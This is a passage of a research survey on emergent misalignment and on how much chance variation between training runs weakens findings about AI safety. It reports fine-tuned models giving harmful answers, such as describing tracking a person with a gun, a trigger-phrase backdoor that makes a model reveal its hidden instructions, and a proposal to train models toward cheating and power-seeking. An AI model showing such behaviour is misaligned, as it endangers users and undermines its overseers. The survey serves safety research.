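For the other models, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. One of them begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust. A model trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, and the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 10, with 10 for a fully aligned answer. The measure of emergent misalignment is the difference between the average scores of the two copies:

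$$\Delta = S_{\text{secure}} - S_{\text{insecure}}$$

### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds, although one model has a result for only one. They counted the effect as present when $\Delta$ was significantly above zero in a statistical test on the completions.

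| Model | Weights | $\Delta$, first seed | $\Delta$, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
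| Six others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 | −0.97 to 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 (not significant) | no result | |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds, three showed it with only one seed, and seven did not show it. (The text of the paper gives six for the last group because it leaves out the model with a single seed.) Both models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that there is probably a size threshold. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, whose size they had to estimate, the correlation between size and $\Delta$ was 0.67.

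The sorting into consistent and inconsistent models is fragile. Llama-3.1-70B missed the consistent group because one of its p-values was 0.051, just above the cutoff of 0.05, even though its average effect was larger than that of Qwen3-235B, which was included. If a slightly different sample of completions had put Llama-3.1-70B in the group, the threshold would have been 70 billion weights. Yet the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and counts as inconsistent. A trend with size is quite likely, but 13 models are too few to locate a threshold, and the largest ones strongly influence the correlation.

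The significance tests also account only for variation between completions, so they can show whether two fine-tuned copies differ, but not whether newly trained copies would. The gaps between the two seeds, across the 11 models with two results, suggest that $\Delta$ has a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 0.5 points. With that much noise, reliably detecting a half-point effect would take about nine seeds per model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the two seeds differed by 1.36 points, more than the entire effect in Qwen3-235B. An experimenter with only one seed would have found the effect in either two or five of the models, depending on the seed.

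If there is a size threshold, it applies to insecure code and not to emergent misalignment in general. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same test. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models, with only 6.9 billion weights each, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Emergent misalignment appeared every time, and the model that had trained on aligned documents was no more resistant than the others. Testing with insecure code alone would have made small models look safer than large ones, which could mislead researchers who use small models as stand-ins for large ones.

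### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein's title refers to their explanation. They saved a checkpoint every few steps and measured how far each model had learned to write insecure code:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{C_{\text{initial}} - C_{\text{current}}}{C_{\text{initial}} - C_{\text{final}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $C$ is a score for the security of the model's code, and it falls as training goes on. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had made an average of 93 percent of its progress by the last checkpoint at which it was not yet significantly less aligned than its control. In five of the seven, it had made at least 90 percent. On this account, a model first learns the task and becomes broadly misaligned only if training continues afterwards, so a developer could avoid the problem by stopping in time.

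OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give users intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate of 3 percent of the default. This kept 97.7 percent of the task performance and reduced $\Delta$ from 2.38 to 0.56.

A checkpoint counted as "safe" if the test found no significant difference, but a test with 720 completions per model can miss a moderate effect. Choosing the last checkpoint that passed also favours those where noise hid the effect. On adversarial prompts meant to bring out misalignment, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved like its control.

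The best point to stop training also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed, after 97 percent of the progress, and at step 12 with the other, after 75 percent. The point at which truthfulness, measured separately, began to decline varied even more. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the whole task before its answers became less truthful with one seed, but with the other the decline began after only 6 percent of its progress, leaving no useful stopping point. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Developers therefore can't rely on the stopping point from an earlier run and have to monitor each new one.

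Early stopping failed for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 39 percent of the progress on average, and no model reached 90 percent without it. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that reckless medical advice is much closer than insecure code to questions about harming people, so a model can hardly learn to give such advice without becoming misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using many different schedules for the learning rate, to see whether any of them led to a solution that fitted the training data as well but did less damage elsewhere. For every pair of runs $A$ and $B$ in which $A$ had the lower training loss $L$, they checked whether $A$ also had the better alignment score $S$, and took the largest such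 advantage:

$$D = \max_{L_A < L_B} \,(S_A - S_B)$$

With only 24 test questions, $D$ was 16 or 17 points out of 100, which could have been mistaken for a real effect. With 320 questions it fell to about 2. The apparent winners had scored well by chance on the particular questions used, much like the best of Jordan's image classifiers. Lower training loss went with worse alignment almost regardless of the schedule, and no run was a clear exception.

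The two studies measure different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the claim that early stopping works. A model may write insecure code about as often at step 8 as at step 40 while its training loss continues to fall, because the loss also depends on how closely the model matches the exact wording of the examples. Stopping early gives up some of that fit, which a developer may not need. Zhang and colleagues also ran the schedule experiment on financial advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no good stopping point for advice data either. Zhang and colleagues tried only one model and one dataset this way and varied the schedule but not the seed, so a better solution may exist that none of their runs reached.

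### Content, format and length

The format of training examples also affects misalignment, which suggests that overtraining is not the whole explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets to change their format but keep their content. They turned a question about blood donation with a bad answer into a request for a program that returns the same bad answer, and they turned insecure code into a conversation in which the assistant recommends the insecure solution. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers for every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5 percent on average. They conclude that training on advice causes considerably more misalignment than training on code with the same meaning.

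This also suggests why the effect spreads to some questions and not others. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity for 822 test prompts and for the training examples, and calculated how far each prompt was from the average training example. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero for the models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer of the network for each model.

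Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, separated the effects of topic and task. They wrote good and bad answers for three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), which made 12 small datasets. Models with 7 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on one dataset, became misaligned on the others too, and more strongly when the task was the same than when the topic was. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to give bad tutoring in finance than bad summaries in medicine. They found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks exactly. The artificial language also made it practical to change a small model's pretraining data, and more misaligned examples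 in pretraining made misalignment spread further from one of the harder tasks.

Even an apparently irrelevant property of the examples can determine the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, which stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers, which another model had written, were also much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

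The length problem concerns how easily a model recovers. Rao and colleagues also reproduced the original effect, so the problem doesn't cast doubt on it. Together with the work on format, though, it undermines the idea that a dataset's harmful content alone determines how misaligned a model becomes. Early stopping is a reasonable precaution for data like insecure code, which has little to do with the questions people worry about, but there is little reason to expect it to work for harmful advice.

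The test questions need as much care as the training data. Li and colleagues made 200 variations of each of the eight original questions by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. Depending on the model, the harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, between versions of the same question. Results based on the original wording of those eight questions are therefore less certain than they appear from the number of sampled answers.

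### What a single altered run shows about cause

Comparing models built by different companies can reveal only correlations. Training a model on deliberately altered data is an experiment, because the researcher decides which model gets which data. But with only one run of each kind, the researcher can't separate the effect of the data from measurement noise and random variation in both training stages.

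The most convincing comparison in Tice and colleagues' study is between the two models that received their documents after midtraining. Both began as copies of the same trained model, which removes the largest source of random variation, pretraining. Both then received the same amount of extra text, half of it ordinary. One chose the misaligned action 0.9 percent of the time and the other 73.5 percent. That difference is far too large to have arisen by chance in such a short final stage, so the content of the documents caused it.

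Strictly, the result holds only for that one pretrained model. Yang and Park's networks had nearly the same loss after pretraining but responded very differently to the same fine-tuning, so another pretrained model might respond more weakly to the same documents. Tice and colleagues' other models make this less worrying. They trained six versions with aligned documents, three on unchanged text and three on filtered text. After post-training, all six chose the misaligned action less often than both the unchanged model and the filtered one, on the article questions and on the held-out ones. The six versions used different recipes, so they are not replicate runs, but it is very unlikely that all of them did better by chance.

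Small differences between datasets may come from variation between training runs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8 percent of cases after fine-tuning on medical advice, 34.5 percent for financial advice and 27.3 percent for sports. With 1,344 answers per model, the usual standard error is a little over 1 point, so financial advice seems clearly worse. But only one model was fine-tuned on each dataset, and a second model trained on the same medical advice might have scored 34 percent. The experiment shows that all three datasets can cause emergent misalignment, but not how they rank.

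The model trained on stories of misaligned AI came out of post-training better aligned than the model trained on unchanged data, but that difference could also be luck. If the improvement is real, developers might want to keep such stories in the training data, and if it was luck, they might want to remove them. Finding out would take several more pretraining runs of both models. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one run at about 20,000 hours on a graphics processor, or $35,000, for a model far smaller than the assistants people use.

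## What repetition costs at the frontier and what is done instead

Tice and colleagues quote $35,000 for one pretraining run. That is a small expense for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, but such companies train far larger models. Whether they could afford to repeat their runs depends on how the price grows with model size, and even if they could, they might prefer to spend the money on something else.

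### The price of one run

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measure the size of a training run with a standard approximation:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. Doubling both the size of the model and the amount of training text therefore quadruples the number of operations.

Madaan and colleagues trained each of their ten models on 256 A100 processors. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 60 hours, so each model required roughly 15,000 processor-hours and all ten about 150,000. Tice and colleagues' models are almost the same size but were trained on more than twice as much text. Each took about 20,000 processor-hours on the H100, a newer and faster chip. By the formula, a run takes about $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations for Madaan and colleagues' models and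 about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ for Tice and colleagues'.

Commercial developers rarely publish such figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million processor-hours, more than 9,000 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' runs, and a cost of about $390 million.

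| Model | Weights | Processor-hours per run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 15,000 (A100) | – |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 20,000 (H100) | $35,000 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| GPT-4.5 | Unpublished | 86 to 396 million (H100) | $130 million to $1.2 billion |

The cost in the Olmo 3 row is for 56 days of training on 1,024 processors, at an assumed price of $2 an hour for each processor. The range in the GPT-4.5 row runs from the estimate with every assumption low to the estimate with every assumption high, so the true figure is probably well inside it.

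xAI trained Grok 4 with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI. Newer models have probably passed it, since the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. By then the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

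### Unaffordable, or not worth the money

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a small part of a company's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their spending in order to sell shares in Hong Kong. One can use these figures to calculate what it would cost to repeat every final training run twice, giving three replicates of each released model.

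| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of two more runs of each | Increase in research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1 billion | 19% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $64 million | 45% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $53 million | 25% |

The figures in the OpenAI row are rough because Epoch AI took the company's total spending from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last months of 2024. It also had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs. Even if final runs cost twice as much as estimated, they would make up only a fifth of the research budget. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and unreleased models.

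One reading of these figures is that repetition is too expensive, which is true for most university researchers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs throughout and gives cost as the reason. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also relies on single runs for its main results, and uses extra seeds only for the comparison that matters most to its conclusions. Repetition may also be too expensive for a company like MiniMax, which would have to increase its research computing by almost half.

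This is harder to believe of OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and it committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The extra billion dollars for the 2024 models would be 2 percent of that $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

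The other reading is that companies could pay for repetition but prefer other experiments. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies devote a great deal of computing to finding out which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has said that a developer wants to be sure of the method before committing to a long and expensive pretraining run. Repeating an earlier run doesn't help a developer choose a method. It occupies a cluster for months and will probably produce a model about as capable as the first.

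The same preference appears where runs are cheap. *SPICE* (2026), on a method for spreading pretraining across many machines, uses one seed per setting for models with only 134 and 551 million weights. The researchers say they would rather spend their computing budget on tuning the settings than on repeats. The price of a frontier run therefore can't be the whole explanation for why runs aren't repeated.

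Three runs per model would also leave much unsettled. By the earlier formula for clean records, two more clean runs would lower the upper bound on the rate of an unseen failure from 95 percent to 63 percent, a poor return on a billion dollars. The runs would be useful mainly for a first, very rough estimate of how much frontier models vary between runs. Even that would show whether a trait like deception varies by one point or by thirty, which nobody outside the companies knows today.

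Waiting and then repeating an older model would be cheaper. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s and used roughly half of it for research. That half could in principle have supplied the processor time to train GPT-4.5 again in about nine days, though in practice the chips are in different data centres. The result would come too late for decisions about GPT-4.5, and the training recipe would be out of date, but the model would still be far closer to a current assistant than any that researchers have trained repeatedly so far.

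### Altered runs at full scale

No leading developer is known to have published a second complete pretraining run of a flagship model. The closest example is a set of ten runs by Madaan and colleagues, several of whom worked in Meta's generative AI group. They used the design of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model but trained on only 210 billion tokens. A large company was therefore willing to repeat a run ten times to calibrate its tests, at a size where all ten runs together cost a tiny fraction of what a flagship costs.

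Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that companies alter their actual training process and study the model that results. He would like these runs to be as close to frontier scale as possible, although he thinks small versions of many of them could also be interesting. The company would presumably not deploy the models. His list has four runs:

1. Remove the influence of earlier AI systems. The company would filter out all AI transcripts and all discussion of how AI systems since 2020 behave, and would keep only a simplified core of its alignment training. Everything that builds capabilities would stay.
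2. Train normally but leave the chain of thought alone. This is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The company would start it off in a clean, simple style and never reward or penalize what it contains.
3. Use every available signal to make the model as aligned as possible. This includes training on the chain of thought, on safety tests and on the readings of tools that inspect the model's internal activity.
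4. Make misalignment as likely as possible. Wherever the training process leaves a choice, the company would pick the more worrying option, for example by rewarding elaborate cheating or long-term power-seeking. It would stop short of training the model directly to misbehave.

The third proposal drew the most criticism. A developer who trains on every test has none left to judge the result, because a high score may mean only that the model has learned the test. The counterargument was that nobody would need to trust this model. Researchers could still check whether it behaved differently and examine its reasoning, as long as the company did not use it or make it the only version. Both points seem right. The run could show how such training changes a model's visible behaviour, but not that the model is safe.

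Another reader asked what the fourth run would cost in total, and whether staff time would limit it to toy models. Greenblatt's description suggests that labour could be a large part of the cost, since the best version needs many new and varied training environments. Computing may matter less than it first appears, because most of the changes in the last three proposals concern post-training, so a company could start from a pretrained model it already has. Only the first proposal clearly requires new pretraining on filtered text.

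Each proposal compares one altered run, or a few, with the company's ordinary model, so chance could account for a moderate difference. The first would also change several things at once. The fourth suits a single run best, because one severely misaligned model would prove that such a recipe can produce misalignment that severe. A good outcome would be reassuring but far from conclusive, since another seed might have produced a misaligned model.

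### Small models as stand-ins

Developers commonly choose training data by trying the options on small models first. To find out how often this leads to the right choice, Magnusson and colleagues built the DataDecide collection. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. They completed all three runs for each recipe at the largest size, but at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the training. The collection took about 820,000 H100-hours, the same as 41 of Tice and colleagues' runs but less than half a percent of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

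Their measure of success is decision accuracy. For two recipes $A$ and $B$, let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the average scores of the three largest models trained on each, and let $\hat y_A$ and $\hat y_B$ be the scores that the small models predict. With $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of all pairs of recipes,

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A - \hat y_B) = \operatorname{sign}(y_A - y_B)\big).$$

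The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the small models correctly pick the better recipe in a pair and 0 otherwise. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right on average. Ranking the recipes using models with 150 million weights got about 80 percent right, leaving some 60 pairs in the wrong order.

Each model was trained on 100 tokens per weight, so the compute needed grows with the square of the model's size, and a run at 150 million weights takes about 2 percent as much as a run at one billion. Trying all 25 recipes at the smaller size takes little more than half the compute of a single run at one billion.

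Some of the errors occur because one recipe overtakes another as models grow. A ranking at one size cannot show this, so Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several sizes. None led to better decisions for the same amount of computing. Chance also causes errors. Suppose two recipes really differ by 1 point and runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing one run of each will then give the right order only 76 percent of the time, even if model size stays the same. For some recipes, the standard deviation at a billion weights was as high as 2 points on most tests. Magnusson and colleagues say it is hard to tell true crossovers from this noise.

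The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the test. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target models' computing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model smaller than the target models did better than chance. A test works well if its scores vary little between seeds or differ widely between recipes.

Changing how the small models are scored can help. On two sets of programming problems, they solved too few for their accuracy to be informative. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability each small model gave to the correct solution, decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80 percent. The same change didn't help with two sets of mathematics problems.

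Replicate runs of a small model can sample every source of chance, but they can't show what changes with size. All ten tests in the main ranking also measure knowledge and reasoning, not behaviors such as refusal. In Chang and colleagues' study of refusal, which used the same collection, comparing one assistant per recipe often put the recipes in the wrong order, even though all the assistants were the same size. Using smaller models could easily make these errors worse.

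Small sets of repeated runs can also provide error bars for other people's single runs. *SPICE* takes its error bar from a study that trained models with 134 million weights on four seeds and found standard deviations in the loss of at most 0.011. If that figure applies, two single runs have to differ by about 0.03 before the gap is unlikely to be chance. The figure may well apply to the models of the same size in *SPICE*, but there is less reason to trust it for the models with 551 million weights. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between their seeds stayed fairly constant while scores rose, which gives some support for applying an estimate from shorter training runs to longer ones.

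### Branching late from one run

Researchers can also train one model most of the way, copy it and finish each copy differently. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* uses this method to estimate noise. The team took a model with 1.6 billion weights that had completed 90 percent of its training and finished it three times on separate sets of text. This takes 1.2 times as much compute as one full run, compared with three times as much for three full runs. The copies averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent over ten tests, a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but their scores on individual tests differed by up to 1.7 points.

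That 0.1 is best read as a lower limit, because the copies share their initialization and the first 90 percent of their data, along with any random effects from that period. Kwok and colleagues found that networks are most sensitive to small disturbances very early in training, which late branching does not repeat. The three full runs with 3 billion weights in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points on an average of ten tests. This is larger than 0.1, as expected, though the tests and models differ.

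Late branching is better for testing the effect of data, as in Tice and colleagues' late-stage comparison, because chance early in training cannot explain a difference between the copies.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used the design to test whether the last text in a model's pretraining affects how it responds to post-training. They started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, that had about 1 billion weights and had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, using a different source for each copy, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then had the same post-training. Pretraining took about 52 billion tokens in total, compared with nearly 300 billion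 for six separate runs.

After fine-tuning on example conversations, the copies were within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, which made all of them refuse less often. For each copy $c$ they measured the loss

$$E(c) = R_{\text{before}}(c) - R_{\text{after}}(c),$$

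where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the copy refuses. The copy that had finished on web text lost 32.2 points and the one that had finished on safety text lost 24.0. The other four gained little or no protection compared with the web copy. A form of reinforcement learning, in which the models practised finding greatest common divisors, also wore down refusal less in the safety copy.

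When two copies received both safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders, the protection also depended on the safety text coming last. A developer who tested the models before the final stage of post-training would have judged them interchangeable, much as Yang and Park's networks looked alike until they were fine-tuned on a new task.

Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three seeds, and the standard deviation of the 8.2-point difference was only 0.9 points. But these runs all started after the extra pretraining, so they don't measure how much chance affected training on the 500 million tokens or on the 49 billion before them. The team also found the effect in a second model family, Pythia, so it is unlikely to depend on one lucky checkpoint.

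### Resetting part of a model

Copies made late in training share too much to behave like independent runs. Zhao and colleagues partly reset 80 copies of Qwen2.5 to try to restore some of the missing variation without new pretraining runs.

The method requires compute only for the additional training, and 80 copies are enough to reveal clusters that three or ten runs would probably miss. The random weights disturb the model far more than a new data order does, because training has to rebuild the connection between what the lower layers compute and what the model outputs.

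Everything below the reset layers still comes from a single pretraining run, so if that run formed a poor internal representation of some subject, all 80 copies share it. The extra training was also too short and narrow to restore the original model's exam performance. Because the copies are only partly repaired, they may vary more than complete replicates would on some traits and less on others. Researchers could test this with models small enough to train repeatedly from scratch, by comparing the spread among those models with the spread among reset copies. Zhao and colleagues' own evidence is less direct, because the similar clusters they saw in small models trained from scratch were on other tasks.

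### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into a single pretraining run. They retrained an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8 percent. The control was the original OLMo 2 model, which saw the same data in the same order apart from these changes.

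Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the expected result. In one, the training text included some test questions with their answers. The model's score rose by about 1 point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times. In another, the model learned to reveal its hidden instructions when a user typed a trigger phrase.

A new experiment added texts about invented people and things to a model's training data. Every thousand steps, a program tested how well the model knew these facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the data that followed. By the end, the model answered 25 percent of questions about them correctly. No fixed dataset could do this, because how often the facts should appear depends on how the particular run is going.

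The obvious danger is that one experiment changes the result of another. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ in a run that includes the set of experiments $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others, where the symbol means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Checking this directly would take many complete runs with different combinations, which is the expense they wanted to avoid.

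They used late branching as a shortcut. Starting from an existing checkpoint, they trained briefly with the data for one experiment at a time, at a higher dose of about 1 percent, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. To check that the method can detect interference, they did the same with the answers to standard tests. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised the score on its harder companion, ARC Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among the ten experiments, although the method didn't suit one of them, which was about memorizing text word for word. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the new model scored 55.15 percent and the original 55.51.

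A research group can thus answer ten questions with one training run, and several groups could share the cost. But all ten answers share the same initialization, data order and computing noise. The error bars can reflect variation between the inserted facts or phrases, but they can't show whether a model from another run would have learned them equally well.

The method also works only for traits that stay separate within a model. A single run can compare two doses of training data, because a model can see one invented fact ten times and another a hundred times. But the same model cannot be generally honest for one experiment and generally deceptive for another. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large part of the data. Emergent misalignment is particularly hard to include, because a narrow set of examples changes the model's behaviour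 everywhere and could spoil the other nine experiments.

Developers rarely put experiments into their training runs. One exception is Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. A company already planning to train a flagship model could add experiments on memorization or knowledge to the run and get results at frontier scale for very little extra money, if it accepts the small risk to the product.

### Which results carry over to larger models

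Unless a developer runs the experiment inside the flagship itself, each of these methods studies a different model from the one people care about. Bordt and Pawelczyk could check how much model size mattered over a limited range, because they also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights. The trigger phrase worked even in the smallest. Leaked test answers had an effect at every size, and the effect grew with size. The training text also included a small number of grade-school mathematics problems, but only models with at least 546 million weights became able to solve such problems. A researcher who had tried this last experiment only at 179 million weights would have concluded that the added problems did nothing.

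Small models therefore seem better at revealing an effect than at ruling one out. Misalignment from insecure code is another example, since it appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. The difference Chang and colleagues found between sharing a pretrained model and sharing only its data held at all three model sizes they tried, but the largest was less than seven times the size of the smallest.

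An intervention can also have less effect when it comes after more training. The 500 million tokens of safety text in Lu and colleagues' main experiment equalled about 1 percent of the tokens the model had already seen. When the team reduced that share, either by branching later or by using less text, the protection weakened and came close to zero at a few hundredths of a percent. For a model that has seen 4 trillion tokens, 1 percent would be 40 billion, so a developer who used only 500 million would probably see no effect. Lu and colleagues did not test whether 1 percent would still work at that scale.

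The amount of chance variation is even harder to extrapolate. Average test scores were steady across seeds at 3 and 7 billion weights, but runs can still split into successes and failures on a particular skill near the size at which it first becomes learnable. Larger models are near this threshold for different skills, so a laboratory that measured the spread of some trait at 1 billion weights could find it much smaller or much larger at 100 billion.

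Magnusson and colleagues' figure of 80 percent decision accuracy applies to a step from 150 million to 1 billion weights, or about a 44-fold increase in computing. Grok 4 used more than 50,000 times as much computing as one of Madaan and colleagues' runs. To measure decision accuracy across a gap that large, someone would have to train several frontier models on different data and compare them with small models trained on the same data. Companies probably already have some of the necessary results from the many large experiments they do before each final run, but they have little commercial reason to publish them.
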